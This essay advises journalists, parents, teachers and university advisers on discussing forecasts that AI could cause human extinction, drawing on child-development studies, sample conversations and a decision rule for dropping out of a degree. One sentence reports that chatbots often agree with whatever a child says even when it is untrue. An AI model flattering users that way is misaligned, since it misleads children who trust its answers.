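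Gizmodo's reply has its own weakness. It says that people who hear such warnings can dismiss Altman or believe him, and that those who believe him must decide what to do. It then brings up a film heroine who sets out to kill an AI researcher. She can't go through with it, and he helps her instead, but a reader may remember only the plan to kill him. An article about a real attack should say plainly that attacking someone is wrong, and that people who believe the warnings can press for laws, join a lawful protest or leave a company.

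Coverage of an attack can also inspire others to imitate it. The World Health Organization reports some evidence that sensational stories about killings have this effect, and points journalists to recommendations for giving perpetrators less attention. Several outlets printed the suspect's name and photograph and quoted the document that police found. They could have reported the charges and the alleged motive without these details, which could give an admirer a hero or a slogan. Journalists should also avoid attributing the violence to mental illness, because most people with mental health conditions never attack anyone.

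Speakers can criticise what executives do without calling them murderers, and should never share a home address. They should also take threats seriously. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that the suspect had called for violence against technology executives. A forum moderator who sees a message like that is closer to the therapist in the Tarasoff case than to someone publishing a general forecast, because the potential victims can be identified and warned. Someone who writes only that they are terrified of extinction has threatened nobody, and calling the police on them could discourage others from admitting their fear. A moderator can message them privately to ask how they are.

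## Talking with children at home and at school

Journalists can word a forecast carefully, but a nine-year-old may hear it from a friend on the school bus, in a version nobody checked. Parents and teachers then have to answer without time to prepare, and they may be frightened themselves.

### What parents have described

Vesti.bg reported that Molly Kinder read the September warnings just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye, and cleared her diary that morning to write about her fears on X. In the same story, a mother from North Carolina went to Washington with the campaign group Pause AI US and showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter. She asked them what they were doing about the threat, and was in tears by the end of every meeting.

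Shammas's CNN story is mainly about the parents' own fear, but children had begun to ask questions too. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* mentions a cybersecurity executive in Texas whose teenagers brought up the "Matrix world" over dinner. In a 2025 AFP story carried by SpaceDaily, one father worried that AI would become a "shortcut" for his children.

Julia Wise wrote about the problem earlier, in her 2024 essay *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She usually imagines her children going to college and getting jobs, but thinks they might instead face a future in which AI kills a lot of people. She writes that she and her husband say "not a lot" to them about this. One daughter became interested in extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to look out of the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, but Wise thinks her children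 can't really grasp anything worse than the Covid pandemic. They worry more about climate change and pandas, because they hear about those from other people.

Wise's older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. This may comfort parents who feel guilty about having had children, but it's weak evidence. Children who can't imagine extinction can't really weigh it, and they may have guessed which answer their parents hoped for.

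Wise has mostly changed how her family lives. Her children still go to school, but she tries to give them more hugs, travel and fun in case life is short. She quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible things such as bathing the children. Wise admits that the quotation doesn't do justice to the work of preventing a disaster, and one reader wondered what survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would think of it. It is still good advice for an ordinary evening with children, and a parent who follows it can also write to a senator afterwards.

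### Whether to bring it up

Unlike an adult, a six-year-old can't vote, organise or make plans around a danger, so parents have much less reason to mention it. They have more reason as the child grows up, since a 15-year-old will soon be able to vote.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he won't hide the risk from AI from his children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thinks that telling children "you may not get to grow up" would distress them without doing any good. A reader asked him how and when he would present the information, and said they knew of no concrete policies for this.

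In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, an opinion piece in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Bernard and McNall focus on children who are already worried. They argue that a child who hears "Don't worry about it" learns not to bring the worry to that adult again. McNall's company sells character education programmes to schools, so she gains if schools think they need help with this. They cite no research for the claim, but a study of children having blood tests gives it some support. Meghan McMurtry and colleagues (2010) showed children aged five to ten videos of their own parents during the test. The children thought their parents looked more afraid when reassuring them than when distracting them.

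The psychologist Susan Clayton makes a similar argument about climate change. In *Being Good Parents Means Having Hard Conversations*, Cripps quotes her as saying that children whose parents avoid the subject "will still know it's a problem", conclude that their parents can't help, and lose confidence in them. Cripps also cites a 2020 survey of 2,000 British children aged eight to 16, in which four in ten didn't trust adults to tackle the state of the planet. The survey fits Clayton's view, but it doesn't show that silence at home caused the mistrust.

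Clayton's argument depends on the child already knowing about the problem. In *How do I tell my kids about AI?*, the writer Erik Hoel says that his children, aged five years, three years and three months, know basically nothing about AI. He wants them to encounter it last, after books, films and the internet. A five-year-old loses very little by waiting. But a 13-year-old with a phone will probably hear about the forecasts even if her parents say nothing, and she may take their silence to mean that they can't cope with the subject.

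In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, a TIME opinion piece, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) worry that people are so consumed by what might go wrong that they ignore "what is beginning to go right". They founded Braidwell, which invests in life-science companies, many of which hope to profit from AI. Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong, and children who hear only about disasters get a distorted picture. But if a child asks whether AI will kill everyone, a parent who talks about new medicines hasn't answered the question.

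Most of these positions are compatible. Parents can avoid raising the subject with a small child who hasn't heard of it, and answer any child who asks. They should probably raise it with a teenager. Between those ages, they can ask whether anyone at school has been talking about AI, and let the child say no.

### What children understand at different ages

In a 1984 review of research on children's ideas about death, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent found that most children learn between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent, that a dead body can't do anything, and that every living thing dies. A four-year-old who hears that AI might kill people may therefore expect them to come back. One parent, replying to Mowshowitz's answer, thought that young children mostly fear their own death and losing the people they love, so the death of everyone else adds little to their fear. A child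 who asks about the end of the world may want to know whether Mum is going to die.

Probability is hard for young children to understand. In 1987 Barbara Wilson and Joanne Cantor showed children the snake pit scene from *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, after telling some of them that most snakes aren't poisonous. The information tended to calm children in second and third grade (about seven to nine years old). But it made children in kindergarten and first grade more upset, apparently because they noticed "poisonous" more than "most". A six-year-old may hear "Most scientists don't think AI will kill everyone" in the same way. Schools usually teach percentages at about ten or eleven, so "a 10% chance" means little to younger children except that somebody important is worried.

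Children also have to judge whether a confident adult is right. A paediatrician writing for KSL (*My kid is already using AI, and yours probably is, too*) says that a six-year-old can't consistently question a source that sounds authoritative, while a 14-year-old is much more capable of doubting it. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2011) found that five- and six-year-olds, like adults, considered how confident and how accurate a speaker was, but only adults lost faith in speakers whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Young children therefore can't easily dismiss someone who is wrongly certain that AI will bring disaster, or a parent who is wrongly certain that it won't.

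Children may ask a chatbot instead. The paediatrician's own four-year-old told her that Siri was only good for the weather, and that "if you want to know real things, you have to ask ChatGPT". Chatbots that Kauk tested typically gave a figure of 10% for the risk of extinction or disempowerment, so a child could be told that number confidently with nobody there to explain it. The Kids Mental Health Foundation warns that chatbots often agree with whatever a child says, even when it isn't true.

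Younger children aren't always the most frightened. In 1983, many people feared that *The Day After*, an American television film about nuclear war, would terrify small children. Cantor, Wilson and Cynthia Hoffner surveyed families by telephone right after the broadcast. Parents reported that children under 12 were much less disturbed than teenagers, and the parents themselves were the most disturbed. Parents can miss their children's fear, but the result suggests that a teenager who understands a grim forecast may need more attention than a six-year-old who repeats it without understanding it.

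### How to answer

Researchers have hardly begun to study children's fear of extinction from AI, so the advice below draws on research about blood tests, snakes, television and climate change. Parents should therefore drop any step that doesn't suit their child. The steps roughly follow the order of SPIKES, the protocol doctors use for breaking bad news.

Bernard and McNall suggest asking a child, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" They say the real fear is often smaller and more specific than the news. The American Academy of Pediatrics gives parents similar advice about disasters and shootings. A parent can also ask where the child heard it, since claims from a film, a friend and a chatbot will each need a different correction.

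Bernard and McNall call naming a child's feeling "Name It To Tame It" and say that it calms the child faster than reassurance alone. The evidence is mixed. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues (2007) found that when adults named the emotion in a photographed face, a brain region involved in fear became less active. But Erik Nook and colleagues (2021) found that adults who named their own emotion first had more trouble changing how they felt afterwards. Naming is still useful for checking what the child feels. If a parent says, "You sound scared," the child can reply that she's angry.

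Adults can answer a child's question truthfully and then stop. When an eight-year-old asked one father whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime, the father said, "Definitely not," because humans couldn't be extinct while the child was alive. The child said that this didn't help. The answer was logically correct, but the child wanted to know whether something terrible would happen.

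A sample answer from Bernard and McNall tells the child that very clever people share the worry and have responded by "slowing down and adding more safety checks". This is too reassuring. Several AI executives have called for a slower pace, but that doesn't mean they have slowed down, and a child who later hears that companies are still racing may feel tricked. "Some of them say they should slow down, and other people are trying to make them" is closer to the truth.

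Parents and teachers can tell children that adults are studying the problem, campaigning and arguing about laws. Cripps adds that frightened children can regain a sense of control by joining in. At five, her daughter excitedly announced that she and a friend would build a machine to remove all the plastic from the ocean. Clayton recommends small jobs such as recycling. There is no equivalent chore for AI, but a child who wants to help can send a drawing to a politician. Cripps also takes her daughters on climate marches. Parents who take a child to an AI protest should look at the placards first, because "I want to grow up" gives a child the message that Mowshowitz thinks helps nobody.

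Asking again a few days later shows children that they can bring the subject up again, but long, repeated conversations about a worry can do harm. Amanda Rose and colleagues (2007) followed schoolchildren for six months and found that girls who went over their problems at length with friends grew closer to them, but also became more depressed and anxious. In ParentMap's *Ask Dr. Laura* (2026), a parent whose 12-year-old worries about climate change and AI has the same fears but doesn't want to "follow her into the dark". It may help to stop after 15 minutes and do something else together.

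### At six, ten and fifteen

At bedtime, six-year-old Sam says a boy at school told him that robots are going to kill everyone. His mother asks what else the boy said, and Sam says that the robots come at night. "That sounds scary," she says. "Are you worried about tonight?" He nods. "No robots are coming tonight," she says. He asks if computers could ever be dangerous. "Some grown-ups think people might build one that's so clever it's hard to control," she says. "They're arguing about rules for that now. It's a job for grown-ups, so you don't have to do it." Then she reads him a story.

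If Sam had been satisfied with the vacuum example, she would have stopped there. She avoids "most" and "probably", and can honestly do so because his first question was about that night. UNICEF's *Parenting in the AI age*, an interview with the researcher Ying Xu, also suggests explaining AI through household objects such as robot vacuums, which follow instructions but don't think or feel as people do. That works for Sam, but an older child may have read that forecasters fear systems that don't do what people want, and will notice if a parent says that AI only follows instructions.

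Aisha, who is ten, tells her father in the car that there's a 10% chance everyone will be dead when she's 20. He asks which part bothers her most, and she says that her brother would only be 14. "So you're sad for him?" he asks. "And scared," she says. "One scientist who works on AI thinks the chance is more than one in ten," he tells her. "That's his guess, because nobody knows how to measure it. Some scientists think it's a lot less likely, and some think it's more likely. I think you'll both grow up." She asks if it could happen. "Yes," he says. "I don't think it will, and a lot of people are trying to make sure it doesn't." She asks if they'll manage it, and he says he doesn't know. On Saturday he asks if she's thought about it since. She says she has, a bit, but she has mostly been thinking about getting a hamster.

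Leah, who is 15, shows her mother a post saying that the man who leads AI safety research at Anthropic admits the company has no plan. They look up what he said. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger did say Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. They also find that he called the risk from current models low. Leah asks what her mother really thinks. Her mother says, "I think it's a real danger, and I'm angry that a few companies get to take the risk for everybody. I don't think it's the most likely thing to happen, but I'm no expert." Then she asks how Leah has been sleeping. Leah admits that she's been watching videos about it until two in the morning.

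Leah and her mother agree that the phone will charge in the kitchen overnight. Justin Matthews, a therapist who spoke to CBS News, advises against researching AI out of fear. Looking up one claim together is different, because Leah has a question and can stop when she has the answer. Her mother also offers to help her find out where their senator stands on AI, and doesn't press her when she says no.

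### When the parent expects disaster

A reader of Wise's essay who had a three-month-old asked how parents who think extinction is likely and close can be honest about it and still protect their child's wellbeing. Aisha's father could tell her she would grow up, since he believed it, but a mother who puts the risk at 80% can't honestly say the same to her child.

If her ten-year-old asks, she could reply, "I hope so, more than anything. I'm more worried than most people, but lots of people who study this think you will." She hasn't told him the number, but she hasn't lied. If her son learns it when he's 20, he may well think she was right to wait, but he could fairly complain if she had promised him that everything would be fine.

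A 15-year-old who asks his mother the same question should hear her real view, and also that most experts who give an estimate put the risk much lower. If his other parent disagrees with her, he should hear that too, so he knows that two people who love him looked at the same forecast and reached different conclusions. She also needs adults to talk to, or her son may end up comforting her.

### What the guides cover

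Most guides to talking with children about AI focus on how children use it. Michigan Public (2025) covers homework and the risks of confiding in chatbots. PBS News (2026) suggests discussing how AI products work, why companies built them that way and how they make children feel. Mitchell Douglass, a child psychiatrist quoted by The University of Kansas Health System (2025), wants parents to start early, so that children know terms such as "algorithm bias" by junior high. The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory on AI and teenagers deals mainly with privacy, simulated relationships and AI literacy.

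In a ParentMap guide, a psychologist mentions Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings and says that parents should fear AI, but then puts "doomsday scenarios" aside to discuss what children do with chatbots in their bedrooms. That is a reasonable choice, since chatbots are already affecting children. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, likewise told CNN that her group concentrates on harms that are happening now. But these guides offer very little help to a parent whose child has asked about extinction.

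General advice on frightening news is more useful. In its guide to talking about violence, the US National Association of School Psychologists recommends brief, simple facts and reassurance for the youngest schoolchildren, help separating reality from rumour for older ones, and real discussion with teenagers. This advice can't simply be transferred to AI, because a teacher can point to the locked doors and the adults on duty after a shooting, but no school can protect its pupils from superintelligence.

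### What teachers should do differently

Parents choose what to tell their own children, whereas a teacher speaks to 30 children from other families, who aren't free to leave. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an article in The American Conservative, gives an example from the writer's Cold War childhood of how this can go wrong. His elementary school teachers described parents dying of radiation in front of their children, and told the class that Soviet missiles were accurate enough to hit the principal's car. He thought it would be a miracle if he reached his tenth birthday. This is one man's memory from decades ago, but the teachers could have taught the class about nuclear war without mentioning the principal's car.

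**Presenting a disputed question.** The philosopher Michael Hand argues that teachers should treat a question as open only if reasonable people can hold different views on it. Whether AI might cause human extinction is open by this standard, because well-informed people disagree about it and can give reasons. Whether to pause AI development is also open, but it is a political question, and in England the Education Act 1996 requires schools to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. A teacher can separate the two questions by discussing the forecast first and the policies in a later lesson.

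With 14- to 16-year-olds, a teacher could present Hubinger's estimate alongside the view of Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers, and that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI. Pupils should also see survey results, or they may think every expert agrees with one of these two men.

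The class could also examine a mistake. *America's great AI freakout has begun* calls the belief that AI will lead to extinction a "fringe opinion among industry experts". But about half the researchers who answered one of AI Impacts' survey questions put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Pupils could work out why both statements were published. One possible explanation is that many experts think extinction might happen but few think it will.

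**Keeping despair out of the lesson.** The North Carolina mother who cried in Congress is a therapist, and she asked CNN not to name her because she didn't want her fears to affect her patients. Teachers have the same reason for restraint, since pupils can't easily tell a teacher's mood from what the teacher knows. If a pupil asks, "Are you scared?", a teacher who is slightly worried can say so. One who has lost hope can avoid both false reassurance and a confession by saying, "I talk about that with my friends rather than in class, but I can tell you what the experts disagree about."

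Maria Ojala (2015) surveyed Swedish high school students about climate change and found that those whose hope went along with taking action tended to say that their teachers accepted pupils' negative emotions and had a positive outlook on the future. This doesn't establish that the teachers produced the hope, because hopeful students may simply see their teachers more kindly.

**Telling parents.** Before a planned lesson, the teacher can send a short note home: "On Thursday, Year 10 will discuss whether AI could endanger humanity. We'll read two short articles by experts who disagree. If your child has been anxious about this, please tell me, and we'll agree on something else for them to do." Parents may know things that the teacher doesn't, such as a recent death in the family. Younger classes don't need a planned lesson. If a seven-year-old asks about AI during another lesson, the teacher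 can give a short answer, talk to the child at break and mention it to whoever collects them.

Schools could also find out which answers work, and they wouldn't have to frighten any children to do it. They could train staff at some schools, chosen at random, to ask questions before answering, then compare how many pupils at each school say they would take a worry to a teacher.

**Noticing a pupil who needs help.** In the 2020 British survey that Cripps cites, 17% of children said worry about the planet had affected their eating or sleeping. If fear of AI affected as many, that would be about five pupils in a class of 30, too many to refer them all to a counsellor. Jenny Matthews, the other therapist in the CBS News story, asks whether the worry is taking over someone's daily life. A teacher might notice that a pupil has been falling asleep in lessons for two weeks, has stopped sitting with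 friends, or asks the same question about AI every day and never seems relieved by the answer. The teacher should then phone the pupil's parents and tell the school counsellor.

If a pupil is short of breath or has a tight chest, the teacher can try an exercise that Matthews recommends. The pupil names five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. The exercise may help with the panic, but the teacher still needs to ask what the pupil is worried about.

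A pupil who talks about wanting to die should see the counsellor or the person responsible for child protection the same day, and an adult should stay with them until one arrives. The teacher shouldn't promise to keep it secret. It's kinder to say, "I have to tell Mrs Khan, because she knows how to help. I'll come with you."

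## Advising young people who want to change their plans

A teenager who has heard a grim forecast about AI may soon have to choose a degree, and can reasonably ask whether to get one at all. Students usually ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Some think AGI will kill them, and others think it will take the jobs they are training for. Anyone who advises them has to decide how much someone else's forecast should change their plans.

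### What young people have done

Alice Blair entered MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, as Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return to MIT.

An August 2025 Forbes article said that fear of superintelligent AI was driving Harvard and MIT students to drop out. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate estimated that about ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years. Harvard and MIT alone have more than 10,000 undergraduates. The estimate is one person's impression, and it doesn't separate students who left for good from those who could return.

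Many more students have asked for advice than have published a decision. In February 2025 a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether to leave (*How do I plan my life*). A 21-year-old in Sweden asked there whether to begin a degree (*Question about my academic situation*, 2025). On LessWrong, a 19-year-old maths student who posts as less wronger numb89 had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and was thinking of getting a manual job and spending the next two or three years travelling and going to parties. Someone who had left a master's degree because of AI replied, "I would suggest no, don't do it."

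Fear of extinction is rarely a young person's only reason for wanting to change plans. The maths student was mainly afraid that AGI would do "brain work" more cheaply by graduation. *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, by another student, lists short timelines alongside the quality of the teaching and a lack of time for other projects. An adviser who argues only about the odds of extinction may overlook other reasons, such as boredom.

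Some changes are much milder. *Uncertainty mapping March 2025* (2025) is by an anonymous blogger who had wanted a career that would take three or four years to enter. After reading that AGI might arrive in three years, the blogger stopped staking everything on that career and spent more time on music and meals with friends.

Documented cases of young people who have stopped saving or decided against children because of AI are harder to find, although researchers such as Nate Soares have talked about not saving for retirement. The clearest precedent is from the Cold War, when RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money.

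In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng wrote that high school students taking courses from Kira Learning were apprehensive about AI. They had heard that it might lead to extinction and didn't want to be part of that. He didn't say how many students felt this way. Ng accuses people who spread fear of having a financial incentive, but he has one too, because his AI Fund has invested in Kira Learning.

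Ng sees these students as scared away from careers that would be good for them. But not wanting to help cause a disaster is a moral reason to avoid working on AI, and encouraging statistics about AI careers don't address it. An adviser could tell such a student that most researchers who give an estimate think humanity will survive, that some people in the field work on preventing disaster, and that taking a school course in AI wouldn't commit them to building it.

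### What advisers recommend, and what they stand to gain

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AGI would very likely end in catastrophe, but in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) he argues that normal life is worth living even for people who share that view. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will worry about that too. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but not for years. He also warns that people who go into AI to make it safer mostly end up making it more capable. Interest in AI brings him readers, but he gains nothing obvious from telling them to keep their jobs and save.

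80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, decided to concentrate on AGI and said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd set out three scenarios in an interview with Qureshi (2026), from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He said that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official, so has more reason to spend time building skills.

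Todd also thinks a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because white-collar pay would have to fall a long way before it dropped below a plumber's. For someone already torn between college and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be. He points out that people have long predicted AI would replace radiologists, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their employment has risen.

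Todd's advice is sensible, but he gave it while promoting a book, and the episode's notes direct listeners to his organisation's job board and one-to-one advising. The organisation and the student also face different risks. An organisation that advises thousands of people can be right on average even if some of them end up much worse off, but each student usually gets one chance to do a first degree at the usual age, with whatever funding comes with it.

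Nikola Jurkovic, who helped run Harvard's student AI safety group, gives much bolder advice. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post from December 2024, he told readers to "speedrun everything". He wrote that anyone planning to do one thing as preparation for another should consider trying the second now, for instance by applying straight to an AI company instead of first spending a year at a less relevant one. More recently, he has suggested that people treat spending 2027 and 2028 in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area as a work trip. Jurkovic openly wants more people to work on AI safety, and he wrote the 2024 post for readers who already accepted his timeline, not for a worried 18-year-old who finds it through a search.

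Teachers and universities have the opposite incentive. A teacher wrote in *Teaching CS during take-off* that if AGI were coming by about 2029, honest advice to pupils would be to leave school as soon as possible, then find an unusual use for AI or learn an old craft. The teacher expected to have to look for another job after telling three to five students this. A pupil might therefore hear "stay in school" from an adult who doesn't believe it. But the school has a good reason to stop one employee's forecast from deciding whether a child gets any qualifications.

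University advisers know the rules on leave, changing subject and returning, which forecasters usually don't. But few advisers know much about AI, and their university usually loses fees when a student leaves. Professors may be better informed, though students don't always welcome their advice. *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur* (2026), on a computer science blog, grew out of conversations with Harvard students, many of whom weren't using AI agents that write code. One reader found the advice to "learn to vibe code" as condescending as telling tradespeople ten years ago to learn to code, and cited a report that the average OpenAI employee receives $1.5 million a year.

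### When leaving is worth it

Suppose a student is thinking of giving up a degree because AGI may arrive before it pays off. Let p be the chance that this happens, and G what she would gain by leaving if it does. Let L be what she would lose by leaving if it doesn't. On average, leaving pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L)

If the loss would be as large as the gain, she should leave only if p is above 50%. If the loss would be four times as large, p has to be above 80%.

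People can easily choose the wrong value for p. A forecaster's median date for AGI is the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. If that date is a student's graduation day and she fully trusts the forecaster, she should set p at about 50%, far below 80%. She also needs to check what the forecast covers. One reply in *How do I plan my life* pointed out that a popular Metaculus question requires an AI only to pass four hard tests. An AI could do that and still be unable to carry out a plan over several weeks or replace an office manager.

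The probability p is also not the chance that AGI arrives at some point in her career, because if it came ten years after she graduated, she would already have used the degree for a decade. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that AGI is not extremely likely even within ten years. He thinks people who work on existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if it comes sooner.

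A leave of absence changes the calculation because it makes L much smaller. Here are some invented values, in units of what she would gain by dropping out if AGI came soon:

| Choice | If AGI arrives before the degree pays off | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Take a year's leave | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Drop out for good | +1 | −4 |

Taking leave beats staying if p is above 0.5/1.3, or about 38%, while dropping out beats staying only if p is above 80%. But if she can take leave, she should compare dropping out with that. She would gain an extra 0.2 by dropping out if AGI came soon and lose an extra 3.5 if it didn't, so dropping out beats leave only if p is above 3.5/3.7, or about 95%. Hardly anyone who has looked at the disagreement among experts could honestly claim to be that sure.

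The size of L depends on the person. An older 80,000 Hours case study of a student called Martin found fairly strong academic evidence that a degree has high financial returns. The Harvard graduate who counted the dropouts would probably have left by the third year but, as an international student, needed the degree to stay in the United States. For someone with a guaranteed place to return to and parents who can pay, L may be quite small.

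### Why the gain is often smaller than it looks

Jurkovic, a Harvard graduate, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, every year in college is a year subtracted from it. This assumes that you would spend the year on something better. When friends asked whether to drop out, Jurkovic replied, "Drop out to do what?" Jurkovic enthusiastically supported a friend who had a full-time job in AI safety waiting, but not one who planned to study alone and look for work, because a student can do both while enrolled, without a gap on their CV. *Fear of Super Intelligent AI*, a LessWrong post sharing the Forbes article, by a friend of the people interviewed, advised against leaving without resilience and a good opportunity already lined up.

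Students who want to help prevent a disaster may include everyone else's lives in G, which makes it enormous, but they should then multiply it by the chance that their leaving changes the outcome. That chance is tiny for most 19-year-olds. Jurkovic himself left the wider AI safety community off his list of the players who matter, because he thought outsiders without much money, reputation or expertise would have little influence. When a reader asked why he felt he had any agency, he said that each additional person made a larger relative difference while so few worked on the problem. He may be right, but a student who leaves also gives up skills that would make her more useful if AGI arrived in 2040.

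For students who only want to enjoy the time left, G is how much more they would enjoy a few years of travelling than a few years at university. G could be negative, because many people make their closest friends at university, and travel may be less fun for someone who is only doing it because they expect to die.

### Savings, debt and children

The calculation for savings differs from the one for degrees because the period is much longer. Suppose a 22-year-old could save $3,000 a year for ten years and earn 5% a year after inflation. By 67 she would have about $208,000 in today's money. If she spends the $30,000 instead and lives to 67, she is $178,000 worse off. If she could never have used the savings, she is $30,000 better off. Counting only money, spending leaves her better off on average if the probability that she can never use the savings is above 178/208, or about 86%.

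Someone could think it 86% likely that AI will transform the world within 45 years and still think it less likely that their savings will become useless. Mowshowitz argues that money could be very valuable in some of the strangest futures. Saving is also the reversible choice, because the money can be withdrawn early. He points out that Americans who empty a retirement account early pay a 10% penalty plus tax, but that after some years the account's tax advantages are worth more than the penalty.

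Borrowing heavily and expecting never to repay is much harder to undo. Mowshowitz asks what people who borrow until 2033 will do if the world hasn't ended by then. If they mean to repay, they have to start preparing now, so they haven't gained much. He makes an exception for mortgages.

He also tells people who want children to have them, because children make the world better even if it then ends, and he would rather exist for a while than never exist. Others think it wrong to bring someone into a life that may be cut short or worse. The formula can't settle this disagreement, since the gains and losses fall partly on a child who doesn't exist yet. An adviser can correct a factual mistake, such as the belief that scientists expect everyone to be dead by 2030, but has no special authority on whether a short life is worth starting. A 20-year-old usually doesn't need to decide yet, but for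 a 38-year-old waiting may amount to deciding against children, and an adviser who suggests waiting five years should mention that.

### How often the forecasts have changed

In December 2024, Jurkovic's median date for AGI was the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In August 2025 he told Forbes that it was maybe four years away. In February 2026 he put the median at the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too optimistic about AI's progress and its effects had been smaller than he expected. In November 2026 he returned it to around the end of 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. His main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on research at Anthropic.

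He deserves credit for publishing these changes, but a student in the class of 2028 who followed him would have changed her mind twice. In December 2024 she would have thought AGI slightly more likely than not to arrive before she graduated. In February 2026 she would have thought it less likely than not, and by November she would have changed her mind again. Her estimate would never have come near 80%, so on those values she should never have dropped out. It could have crossed the 38% line for a year's leave, but a wrong decision about leave would have lost her only a year, not her degree. Students can reasonably act on the forecasts when they can reverse their choices.

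Changing forecasts affect smaller choices too. The Harvard graduate's median forecast fell from 20 years away in the first year of college to three in the last year, then later rose to five. The student avoided almost all demanding courses to make time for AI safety research, and now regrets not taking more advanced statistics, which turned out to be necessary for the research.

Forecasters differ from one another by much more than a single forecaster's estimates change over time. A student who had read only AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which forecast that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, would hardly consider leaving school.

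### What an adviser owes a student

An adviser first has to know whether the university will hold a place, for how long, and what happens to a scholarship or visa, because a student can't easily learn these things from a forecaster. If the adviser knows little about AI, it's enough to say so and show the student the views of two or three informed people who disagree. Repeating the most confident view would be worse than admitting ignorance.

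An adviser who has a view should give it with its uncertainty and explain what the student would lose if it were wrong. An honest adviser might say, "I think there's a 40% chance that AGI arrives before you finish. If I'm wrong and you've left, you'll be 25 without a degree." "College is pointless now" expresses only the adviser's mood, but the student may still act on it.

The adviser should also suggest the steps that are easiest to undo, such as dropping one course, changing subject, spending a summer at an AI safety organisation or taking a term off, before the student considers anything permanent. They should agree on a date to talk again, well before the deadline for returning from leave. A student who has told everyone that the world is ending may find it embarrassing to come back, and Mowshowitz warns that people find it harder to admit a mistake when the consequences seem too dire.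 It helps if someone has said in advance that returning would be a good result.

Mowshowitz also tells readers to work out their own view instead of adopting his or those of people around them. He saw some people change their lives during an earlier scare over a prediction that made little physical sense, and he cites someone else's report of dozens of such cases. He thinks they believed it largely because people around them did. An adviser can ask a student to explain the forecast without naming anyone who believes it, and a student who can't do that isn't ready to give up a degree because of it.

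If a student of 18 leaves her studies because of an adviser's forecast and the forecast turns out wrong, she has to live with the result, while the adviser still has a job. Anyone who urges her to leave should be able to say who will pay for her to go back. If nobody will, the adviser is asking her to take on all the risk of a prediction that she didn't make and can't check.

### If timelines really are short

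People who expect AGI soon object that cautious advice can do harm too. If it arrives in 2028, a student told in 2025 to finish her degree will have spent her last free years on coursework, or will have missed the only period when she could have helped. They are right that "stay" is not a neutral answer. The formula includes that harm as G, and an adviser who never mentions it is as one-sided as a forecaster who never mentions L.

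But an adviser can help students give up less by staying in college. The Harvard graduate designed a special major with fewer requirements and estimated that this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety work. The same essay describes college as a "waiting room", where students keep applying for jobs and research programmes and leave when they get one. Students who mainly want to enjoy their lives can also do that in college, by choosing subjects they like and seeing their friends. If the forecast is right, they will have lost much less than the objection implies.

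For some students, the right advice is to leave university. A 21-year-old might have a paid offer for work she cares about that won't be open next year, and a university that will hold her place for two years. An adviser who talked her out of leaving because dropping out is usually a mistake would be judging her by the outcomes of students in different circumstances.

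## Recruiting students with warnings of catastrophe

A student who gives up a degree to work on AI safety may have first heard grim AI forecasts from a recruiter. Student groups and nonprofits look for people who could help prevent an AI catastrophe, and some have large budgets. Kairos, which supports student groups and runs training programmes, has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic fund formerly called Open Philanthropy (Kairos, 2026). A recruiter wants the listener to join something, and so has more reason than a journalist to make the danger sound certain and the decision urgent.

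### How students enter the field

*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on the careers of people working on catastrophic risks. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, so Kairos is funding Chin and Rodskog to find students who could start one. They search LinkedIn, Reddit and chat communities, then assess candidates in a short call.

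AI safety groups often run reading courses. OAISI, Oxford's AI safety group, offered one in early 2025 that took two hours a week for six weeks, in classes of five to eight students with a facilitator. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million, and more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses, which grew out of reading groups in Cambridge.

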